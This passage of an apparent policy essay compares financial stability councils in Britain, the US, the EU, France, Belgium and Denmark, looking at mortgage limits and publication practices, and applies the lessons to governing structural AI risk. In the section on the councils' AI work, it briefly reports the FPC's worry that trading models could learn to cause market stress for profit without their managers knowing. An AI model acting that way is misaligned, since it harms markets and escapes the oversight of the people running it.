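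The old rule expired that May, and the banks agreed to go on applying it voluntarily. The central bank's new study reached the same conclusion, and in January 2018 the bank proposed a measure with broadly the same effect that applied to each bank's whole mortgage portfolio. This time the government supported it, according to the ESRB's *Assessment of the Belgian notification in accordance with Article 458* (2018). The rule was due to take effect at the end of April, about 11 months after the old one expired. It required €1.5 billion of capital, of which €0.9 billion came from the part that banks were already applying, so the earlier refusal probably meant about €0.6 billion less capital for a year. Belgian ministers have not always been the reluctant side. A later finance minister, Alexander De Croo, asked the central bank to act on mortgage lending, according to The Brussels Times' *Banks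 approve mortgages too readily at low interest, says National Bank*.

### France: the minister's committee decides

France's economy minister chairs its High Council for Financial Stability, the HCSF, which can set mortgage rules itself. Four of its eight members come from the central bank and the regulators, and three are outside experts. Only the central bank governor can propose measures.

In October 2019, four months after an ESRB warning, the council published its own diagnosis of the housing market. In December it recommended that borrowers spend no more than 33% of their income on loan payments and repay within 25 years, with exceptions for 15% of each bank's new lending. In January 2021 it raised the income limit to 35% and the share of exceptions to 20%. Because banks were following the recommendation unevenly, the council decided in September 2021 to make it binding from 1 January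 2022.

The binding rule therefore came 27 months after the diagnosis and about three months before a presidential election. It also affected many borrowers. The share of new loans with payments above 35% of income fell from 32.3% in early 2020 to 13.2% in the second quarter of 2022, though the limits were not binding for most of that period.

The harder test was whether the council would keep the limits in a slump. As interest rates rose, new mortgage lending fell from about €235 billion in 2022 to €119 billion in 2024. Under the cap, a household with €4,000 a month can spend €1,400 on payments, which over 25 years supports a loan of about €371,000 at 1% but €262,000 at 4.11%, roughly the rate in early 2024. Without the cap, it could have borrowed more by spending more of its income on payments, so the industry has some basis for complaining that the limits made the slump worse. The central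 bank estimates that they caused less than a tenth of it. The council made only small concessions in 2023, such as ignoring the interest on bridging loans, and kept the limits in March 2025.

Having a minister as chair has not settled the question of legitimacy in France. In *Rapport d'information sur l'impact de la fixation du taux d'effort*, a report to the National Assembly's finance committee, Jolivet (2026) complains that none of the council's eight members is elected. The minister is one of the eight, but French ministers have to give up any seat in parliament. Jolivet wants to add a deputy and a senator. The ECB opposed a 2024 bill proposing the same because it thought members of parliament would compromise the council's independence.

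Jolivet's hearing with central bank officials in June 2026 shows how hard it is to separate technical choices from political ones. He wanted banks to consider how much money a household has left after its payments. A couple with €10,000 a month who spend 40% of it on a mortgage still have €6,000, while a couple with €2,500 who spend 35% have €1,625. Philippe Mongars of the central bank objected that such a test could favour richer households. Jolivet replied that this was a purely political argument and that the council had no democratic mandate to make it, although his own proposal was political too.

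### The chair or the tool

| | Denmark | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Central bank governor | No committee | Economy minister |
| Who proposes | The council | The central bank | The central bank governor |
| Who decides | The government | The federal government | The council |
| Result | Bank buffers accepted; limit on interest-only loans refused | Higher risk weights refused in 2017, accepted in 2018 | Mortgage limits binding since 2022 |

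France has the mortgage limits and Denmark does not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the chair mattered most. The power to decide explains these cases better. It also fits the British record, where the central bank governor chairs a committee whose members include the heads of the agencies that write the rules. Edge and Liang's later finding is consistent with this explanation too, since countries used the buffer more often when a committee or ministry controlled it directly.

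The French case does not disprove the view that politicians delay, though. Danish and Belgian ministers did delay or refuse, and the Danish refusal concerned the measure voters would have felt most. The French minister was in an easier position. The law had already given the council its power, whereas a Danish minister would have had to ask parliament for the limit. In France, the governor had to make the proposal, and eight people shared responsibility for the decision. The French rules may also have been easier to keep because a minister who wanted to loosen them would have needed a proposal from the governor.

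France is therefore evidence for a ministerial chair only where the central bank controls the agenda and the minister shares responsibility for the result. The Treasury Secretary chairs FSOC without this division of labour, and the council's policy on designation has changed with the administration.

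## What the councils publish and who questions them

Outsiders can't easily judge a council by its results, because a quiet year may reflect good policy or good luck. Lawmakers have therefore made all three councils report on their work and answer questions about it, and the FPC has to explain the most.

### Published by law and by habit

The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the FPC to publish a record of each meeting within six weeks, including a summary of the deliberations behind each decision. The committee may withhold information if publishing it would be against the public interest. It must also publish two Financial Stability Reports a year. The Chancellor's remit letter and the committee's reply to each request in it are both public.

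After each Financial Stability Report, the Chancellor and the Governor must meet to discuss it, and the government publishes minutes, which are less useful. The *Meeting minutes* (2026) for 26 February came out 20 weeks later, on 16 July. They record the Chancellor noting the report's release and then summarise its contents, which had been public since December.

Dodd-Frank requires FSOC to report to Congress every year. Each voting member must also sign a statement on whether the government and the industry are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability and, if not, what else they should do. These statements could bring out dissent, but members have tended to sign a joint letter. The Treasury issues a short "readout" on the day of a meeting. Under its own policy, the council also publishes minutes, after approving them at its next meeting.

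The ESRB must publish an annual report. It can also choose to publish an account of its board's deliberations, but it normally publishes only about a page of conclusions. It usually releases its risk dashboard, a set of indicators of systemic risk, at the same time. Its compliance reports, which grade the responses to its recommendations, come out much later.

| | FPC | FSOC | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
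| Account of a meeting | Record with reasons | Readout, then minutes | Statement of conclusions |
| Time to publish, recent meetings | 11 days (June 2026) | Same day for the readout; 6 to 15 weeks until members approved the minutes | 7 days (June 2026) |
| Members' own views | Not attributed | Attributed in open sessions only | Not attributed |
| Regular reports | Two a year | One a year | One a year, plus the dashboard |
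| Main questioners | Commons Treasury Committee | House and Senate committees | European Parliament's economic committee |

### Two meetings in one week

In March 2026, a war in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices. FSOC met on the 25th and the FPC on the 27th, so their accounts of those meetings show how much an outsider could learn from each body about the same shock.

The FPC was more worried than FSOC. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the financial system had been resilient so far, but the shock was likely to interact with weaknesses the committee had already identified, including in government debt and private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies). FSOC's staff told its members that volatile markets had not led to systemic stress, and that American markets had suffered less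 than European and Asian ones because the United States exports more energy than it imports.

FSOC's minutes give the staff's evidence on private credit in enough detail for a reader to follow their reasoning and see where it might fail. If a company worth $100 million borrows $45 million from a private credit fund, and the fund borrows half of that, $22.5 million, from a bank, the company would have to lose more than three-quarters of its value before the bank lost anything. The staff therefore thought that banks were well protected. But they also told the council that nobody knew exactly how much banks had lent to such funds, and that there was public concern about whether the funds were valuing their software investments properly. If the company were really worth $50 million, the bank's loan would be 45% of its value instead of 22.5%.

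The Financial Stability Oversight Council's account reveals almost nothing about what the members thought. It covers their part in one sentence, which mentions questions and a discussion about banks and private credit funds. It would not show whether a member found the staff's figures unconvincing. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), the only account available for the first six weeks, also omitted the figures. It stated that members "noted the resilience of the financial system".

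In the 25-minute public part of the meeting, members approved the proposed guidance on designating companies without opposition, and the minutes attribute the reasons to members by name. Staff had presented possible revisions in a closed session in December, and the Treasury gave no further details at the time, according to regreport.info's *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms* (2025). Any argument over the proposal would have taken place in private between December and March.

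FSOC's stated policy, as Mondo Visione reproduces it, is to open its meetings "whenever possible", given the confidential information it handles. Its next three meetings, in May, July and September 2026, were entirely closed.

Closed meetings can still lead to useful publications. In May the staff reported that cross-border activity in the American repo market, where firms borrow overnight or for short periods against bonds, was three times larger than earlier measurements had suggested. It made up about $4.1 trillion of a $13 trillion market, and roughly half of it involved hedge funds. The Financial Stability Oversight Council published these findings in its minutes, so anyone who lends in that market could use them. The members' discussion of the risks from artificial intelligence at the same meeting again takes up one sentence in the minutes.

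The FPC's records contain more reasoning than FSOC's minutes, because the FPC has to justify its decisions, while FSOC's staff mostly describe conditions. But the FPC decides by consensus, and its records don't identify which members held which views. In July 2026, for example, the public learned that some members feared the planned leverage changes could increase risks in financial markets, but not how many did or whether they were the outside members.

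Of the three councils, the ESRB publishes the least about its discussions. On 25 June 2026 its board judged that cyber risk had become severe, its highest rating, and that other risks had eased. Although these ratings rarely change, the European Systemic Risk Board's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026) explains the decision in one sentence, which attributes a "structural increase" in cyber risk to the capabilities of the newest AI models. The document doesn't report votes or names, or whether any of the 37 voting members thought the rating was too high.

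### Westminster

The House of Commons Treasury Committee obtains some of the information that the FPC's records leave out. It calls the Governor and other members to give evidence, and can ask each of them for their personal views. External members also send it written reports on their own views. Much of what the public knows about how the Bank monitored pension funds' borrowing before the 2022 crisis comes from letters its deputy governor wrote in reply to the committee's questions.

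The Treasury Committee also holds hearings on new appointments. It cannot block them, but in 2017 Charlotte Hogg, a new deputy governor whose job came with a seat on the FPC, resigned after the committee reported on her failure to disclose that her brother had a senior job at Barclays. MPs are better placed to judge conduct than to tell a Governor that a capital buffer should be 3%, and the Governor would be free to ignore their advice on the buffer.

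### Congress and its auditor

The Treasury Secretary must testify about FSOC's annual report to a House and a Senate committee each year. The Secretary also answers for taxes, sanctions and the national debt, and each member of Congress has only a few minutes. Members are entitled to ask about whatever worries their voters, so the council can face little scrutiny at a hearing. When Scott Bessent appeared before the House Financial Services Committee in September 2026, both parties' anxieties about AI took up much of the attention, according to *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026).

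The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, has been more persistent. It has examined how FSOC makes decisions rather than its accounts, since there is little spending to audit. The council's office and its insurance expert have a combined budget of $9.3 million for fiscal 2027, according to Newsroom America.

In 2012 the GAO, the federal auditor, reported that the public had too little information about FSOC's decisions and activities to assess its progress. The council revised its transparency policy in 2014. That November the GAO criticised how it designated companies, saying that its public explanations were thin and that it had relied only on a company's distress, one of the two grounds in the law. Within weeks FSOC designated MetLife on the same ground. In February 2015 it adopted new procedures that gave companies earlier notice that they were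 under review. The GAO's criticism led to more openness and better treatment for companies, but it did not change how the council judged them.

In 2016 the GAO made its most far-reaching suggestion, that Congress consider bringing FSOC's powers and mission into line. It pointed out that when risks cut across many firms, the council could only make recommendations. Congress has not acted on the suggestion.

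### The European Parliament

The chair of the ESRB must appear before the European Parliament at least once a year. Lagarde (2025), in *Hearing at the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*, reported in part of her opening statement on 3 December on the board's meeting two weeks earlier. Most of this was already public, since the ESRB had published its conclusions on 27 November. She stressed that financial stability is "about what could happen, not what is likely to happen", which is a good reason not to read the board's statements as forecasts.

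Lagarde said the board was concerned that recent changes had made Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, less prudent. She also asked the committee to help protect the data the ESRB needs while the EU simplifies its reporting rules. The committee had just written a report on financial stability, a year after she complained to it that the subject was fading from public debate. That is some evidence that hearings influence what parliamentarians pay attention to, though such a report does not oblige the Commission to propose anything.

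The ESRB's disagreements with the Commission also become public in Parliament, though the board's own statements rarely show them. In October 2025 the head of the ESRB's secretariat, Francesco Mazzaferro, appeared before the same committee and criticised a Commission proposal that would let insurers guarantee losses on bundles of bank loans without putting up money in advance, under rules meant for simple and safe deals. If the insurer then failed to pay, the bank would have to bear losses it thought it had passed on. At the December hearing he urged action on jointly issued stablecoins, which the Commission had resisted.

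The third channel is private. According to the ESRB, its chair held two confidential meetings with the economic committee's chair and vice-chairs in the year to March 2026, the legal minimum. Those present can ask about individual countries or banks, which no one could do in public. But they can't tell their colleagues what they heard, and if they think the ESRB is too timid they can't easily explain why, so they can do little with the information.

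### Do published warnings work?

In *Financial Stability Reports*, a study for the IMF, Čihák and colleagues (2012) found that countries with better financial stability reports tended to have more stable financial systems. They found only a weak link between stability and publishing a report at all. The first result may mean only that competent central banks also write good reports.

The FPC published its 2018 assessment of pension funds' borrowing, but the assessment didn't tell any regulator to act by a set date, and no binding rule followed until after the crisis. The ESRB published both its warning to Austria about housing and its later recommendation. Austria adopted a binding limit only after the recommendation, so publication can't explain the difference.

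Publication seems to matter more for strengthening other kinds of pressure. FSOC's 2012 proposals on money market funds would have put little pressure on the SEC if only its commissioners had seen them. Because FSOC published them, anyone could ask the commissioners what they planned to do.

### The case for keeping quiet

The best-known argument for secrecy in Britain comes from the run on Northern Rock. On the evening of 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The support was meant to calm customers, but the next day they were queuing to take out their money. A council may likewise cause a run by announcing that a certain kind of firm is vulnerable to one. Firms may also stop sharing information with a council that publishes it.

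The strength of this argument depends on how much sooner a regulator would fix the problem if the warning were public. Suppose a weakness has a 4% chance each year of causing a run until a regulator fixes it, which takes five years after a private warning and two after a public one. The chance of a run before the fix is about 18% with the private warning and 8% with the public one. Publishing is better unless the announcement itself has more than about a 12% chance of starting a run. If publicity saves only six months, that threshold falls to 2%.

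For housing, the risk from publishing is close to zero because homeowners can't sell quickly. For a named bank, it could be far above 12%. Most of the councils' subjects lie in between, and for these the fear of publishing looks exaggerated. In 2012, FSOC explained why investors in money market funds had reason to run, and its explanation didn't set off a run. Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2014), in *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability*, studied the reports, speeches and interviews of 37 central banks. They found that stability reports moved share prices, mostly when the reports were optimistic, and tended to calm markets. But speeches had large effects during the financial crisis, so timing matters, and none of the reports announced that a particular bank was in trouble.

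When a council warns privately, outsiders also cannot tell how strong the warning was or whether the recipient ignored it. The ESRB's two confidential warnings of 2011 may have been excellent, but voters in the countries concerned could not ask their governments about them. The FPC's power to withhold sensitive information is a better compromise if the committee publishes the material once the danger has passed, because officials then know that someone will eventually read it.

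Decisions are also hard to keep confidential on a board of 78 institutions. The ESRB put its stablecoin recommendation under embargo until publication, according to slides it prepared for the Council. Five days after the board adopted the recommendation, Bloomberg's *EU Watchdog Pushes Multi-Issuance Crypto Ban on Crash Fears* (2025) reported the vote, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, and mentioned two of the companies it could affect. For almost three weeks after that, holders of those companies' tokens could read that the ESRB wanted a ban but could not read its reasons.

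## What the record suggests for bodies charged with structural AI risk

The five banks that sold the same bond each made a sensible choice and lost most of their capital as a result. Some researchers expect AI to cause harm in a similar way, even if nobody misuses it and every system works as intended. They call this structural risk.

### A risk with no culprit

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed the idea of structural risk because policymakers were sorting AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in the causal chain. A structural view also looks at how a technology changes people's incentives, and how existing incentives shape the technology. One example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the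 emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors and the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Other engineers under the same pressure might well have done the same.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme version of structural AI risk. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI companies' profits would need its citizens less, as some oil-rich states do now, and would have less reason to listen to them. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and governments that keep people in charge would lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent and might even lead to human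 extinction.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges scenarios like those in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. AI has improved without interruption so far, but the loss of influence is much harder to check because there is no agreed way to measure it. Some structural risks depend on neither assumption. For example, a government can become dangerously dependent on a few AI suppliers even with today's models.

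### What the financial councils do about AI

The three councils have the narrower job of watching AI's effects on the financial system. In an assessment the Bank of England published in April 2025, the FPC raised concerns about AI in lending and insurance decisions, AI in trading, reliance on a few outside suppliers, and cyberattacks. Its most unusual concern was that trading models might learn that market stress raises their profits and then act to cause it without their managers knowing. About half of the firms in a 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used.

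The FPC chose to monitor these risks before adding new measures. The House of Commons Treasury Committee called the authorities' approach "wait-and-see". *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, by then a deputy governor, disagreed in a letter and said the Bank was running simulations that cover herding, where many AI systems make the same trade at once.

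In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the ESRB's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) rank the features of AI that could make a crisis worse, putting the difficulty of monitoring AI first and the small number of suppliers second. They think existing tools will probably be enough if authorities adjust them, for example by using circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move, in more markets. They also suggest making AI providers bear some of the losses their products cause. The paper is advice to the board and not a formal recommendation, so nobody has to act on it or explain why they haven't.

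EU macroprudential authorities could not impose that last idea themselves, because AI providers are not financial firms and most are based outside the EU. An EU law on digital resilience covers financial firms' critical IT suppliers, but according to Cecchetti and colleagues it applies only to the suppliers' cloud services and does not address the systemic risks they create.

FSOC first listed AI as a risk in December 2023, as Insurance Journal reported at the time. Its current work leans toward promoting innovation. The minutes of its December meeting (FSOC, 2025) list an AI working group as one of four areas of work, under a plan that includes "a pro-growth agenda". FSOC's office and the Treasury then held four roundtables with industry, the last in May 2026 (US Treasury, *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, 2026). According to FSOC's (2026) summary of that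 last meeting, the talks will inform recommendations on "barriers to innovation", while the working group explores AI's benefits and monitors its risks. Participants also raised some risks, and wanted regulators to discuss who is liable when an AI agent makes a purchase.

The councils also disagree about the AI boom. In March 2026 the ESRB rated a sharp fall in markets as a severe risk, and noted that the weight of AI-related firms in the main American share index could speed up the fall. In October Scott Bessent, who chairs FSOC, dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the boom, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026).

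### A stability board for AI

None of this gives the councils responsibility for AI's effects on jobs, elections or public services. The best-known proposal to extend the financial model that far is "The AI Power Paradox", a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection. It called for a "technoprudential" approach that would look for threats to global stability without stifling innovation. It proposed a scientific panel to establish the facts, a US-Chinese effort to avoid an AI arms race, and a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board.

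The board proposed by Bremmer and Suleyman would bring national regulators and standard-setters together to manage disruption from AI. They also wanted technology companies to take part in governing AI, because the companies control it. That is a large departure from the financial councils, on which no commercial bank has a seat. The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations, so an AI board copied closely from it would have no power to bind its members.

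The United Nations' advisory body on AI also mentioned a "techno-prudential" model in its interim report of December 2023. Its 2024 final report recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue but did not propose an agency with its own powers.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already explained why such a board would struggle. Countries need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, a way to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. Financial regulators had much of this before 2008, since bank capital could be measured and most countries had an agency that checked it. Most structural AI risks have no comparable measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some indicators, such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major company decisions that AI makes, but concede that reference points for judging them are hard to find.

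Two more of their objections apply to any council. They think limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because companies will look for ways around limits that cost them money, and countries that adopt limits may fall behind those that don't. They also warn that using the state to contain AI's economic power makes people depend more on the state, when AI may also be weakening their influence over it. A stability council is part of the state. Outside members and published reasons would help a little but wouldn't answer this objection.

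### The powers of today's AI bodies

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers. It enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These powers apply to one developer at a time, so in financial terms the Office is mainly a microprudential regulator. The Act also uses "systemic risk" differently from finance, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models.

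Pre-release testing in the United States is harder to classify. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That is a soft power, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The FPC must publish how it expects to use each of its powers of direction, whereas developers in the United States have much less guidance on how the government will use its powers.

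The UK AI Security Institute tests models and publishes research, but it cannot order a developer to change anything. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committee decisions bind ministers, so this one could tell government departments how to use AI. To bind companies, it would need a regulator with the right powers or a new law.

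International bodies mostly report and advise. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that in September the United States proposed to China a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. This would help in an emergency but would not limit what either country does.

| Body | What it can do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Enforce rules on developers of general-purpose models, with fines | Hard, for single developers |
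| US pre-release testing | See models early if developers agree; the Commerce Department can use export controls | Soft on paper, hard in one case |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and publish findings | Soft |
| UK Cabinet committee on AI | Bind ministers and their departments | Hard inside government, soft outside it |
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence | Soft |
| US–China notification (proposed) | Share news of incidents | Soft |
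| Geotechnology Stability Board (proposed) | Coordinate national regulators | Soft |

None of the bodies charged with structural AI risk appears able to make a recommendation that another regulator must either follow or refuse in writing. Such a power would be relatively easy to create, because it needs no new rulebook, and it would suit a risk that crosses many sectors.

### Two hundred offices and three suppliers

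Suppose a country has 200 benefits offices, and each hands its claims to an AI system and lets most of its caseworkers go. Supplier A serves 120 offices, B serves 60 and C serves 20. Each office plans to switch suppliers within a month if its own fails. But B and C together have room for only 30 more offices, so if A fails, 90 have no service. If A and B both rely on the same underlying model, a fault in it stops 180 offices, and C may have room for ten. Each office's plan looks sound to its own auditor but, as with the five banks, everybody needs the same way out at once.

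As a buffer, the government could require each office to keep enough trained staff to handle a quarter of its claims by hand, starting with the most urgent. Suppose this costs £150,000 a year per office, or £30 million in all, and would save £500 million in a failure that stopped most offices. It would pay for itself if the chance of such a failure were above 6% a year. Kulveit and colleagues would stress a further benefit, that a state whose services need people has more reason to consider their interests. A council that had to justify each measure by the cost of outages would miss this benefit.

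British finance offers a precedent for the supplier half of the problem. In 2021 the FPC recommended further measures on suppliers that many financial firms share. Parliament created a regime for "critical third parties" in 2023, and the regulators published rules in November 2024. In July 2026 the Treasury named the first four, the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Stanciuc 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). It added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

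The first supplier came under supervision about five years after the recommendation, even though the sector had experienced regulators and the committee's members largely agreed. The regulators are still consulting on how to recover the cost of the work, as Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports.

The regime makes suppliers more reliable, but it doesn't limit how many firms use the same one. The FPC expects that some providers of AI models may qualify in future. A Bank of England and FCA survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms (Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*), but that figure doesn't measure how often firms use the same supplier. The FPC has listed suppliers' market shares among the data it uses, and these come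 closer to what a council would need.

Each council's design would handle the benefits offices differently:

| | FPC design | FSOC design | ESRB design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures the dependence | The council's own staff, with data from regulators | Member agencies, or a research office that can demand data from suppliers | Member authorities, mostly as totals |
| Who can order a change | The council, through a regulator | Two-thirds of members, including the minister, for a named supplier | Nobody |
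| Which tool | A staffing minimum for all offices, if parliament has already listed it | Closer supervision of supplier A | A recommendation to the government, with a deadline |

The FPC's design fits an AI council best, but only if the council has regulators to carry out its orders. When the FPC asked the PRA and FCA to limit mortgages, they already had rules, data and staff. Benefits offices, by contrast, usually answer to a ministry, which would have to pay for the reserve staff out of its own budget.

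The FSOC design would supervise the wrong company. Supervision might make supplier A safer, but it would do nothing about supplier B, and offices that switched from A to B would still depend on the same model. Supervising the model's developer makes more sense, but the developer may be in another country, and a domestic one could challenge its designation in court, as MetLife did.

A council modelled on the ESRB would have the widest reach of the three, since it could write to the benefits ministry and the government's purchasing agency without a new law. Its weak point would be its data, because totals would show that 200 offices used AI but not which offices shared a model. The government could also truthfully reply that every office had a contingency plan, and the council would have to be willing to call that answer inadequate.

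In Britain today, the AI Security Institute could test the shared model, but a test wouldn't show how many offices rely on it. The Cabinet committee could make departments keep staff, if its members agreed to pay for them. The critical third parties regime covers only suppliers to the financial sector. These gaps look like the "underlap" that Turner and Tucker found in British financial regulation before 2008.

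### A danger that may never cause a crisis

Several of the financial rules, including those on money market funds and pension funds, came only after a crisis had shown the need for them. Structural AI risks may not cause such a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues describe a path on which people's influence shrinks while growth is strong, services improve and crime falls, so a council that waited for visible damage would have nothing to act on.

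The FPC settled its normal buffer rate in a quiet period, which suggests a better approach. Governments could likewise make a staffing minimum for public services the default if they set it before offices let their caseworkers go. Afterwards, offices would have to find and train new ones, and the minimum would look like a large new expense with no obvious benefit.

Cecchetti and colleagues point out that regulating early can slow useful innovation and regulating late can mean losing control, and they favour phasing rules in. Setting a staffing minimum too early would do modest harm and be easy to reverse, since a government can cut staff later. A limit on how many offices may use one supplier would be riskier, because it could force some of them to use a worse system.

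A council for AI would also have to avoid becoming dependent on the AI industry, since that dependence is one of the risks it would monitor. Cecchetti and colleagues want supervisors to build their own AI where possible, because using commercial tools could leave them too reliant on the industry's assurances. They compare this with the years before 2008, when banks often knew far more than supervisors about the risks of their complex derivatives. Financial councils can at least measure what they regulate without using the firms' own products, which a council for AI may be unable to do.
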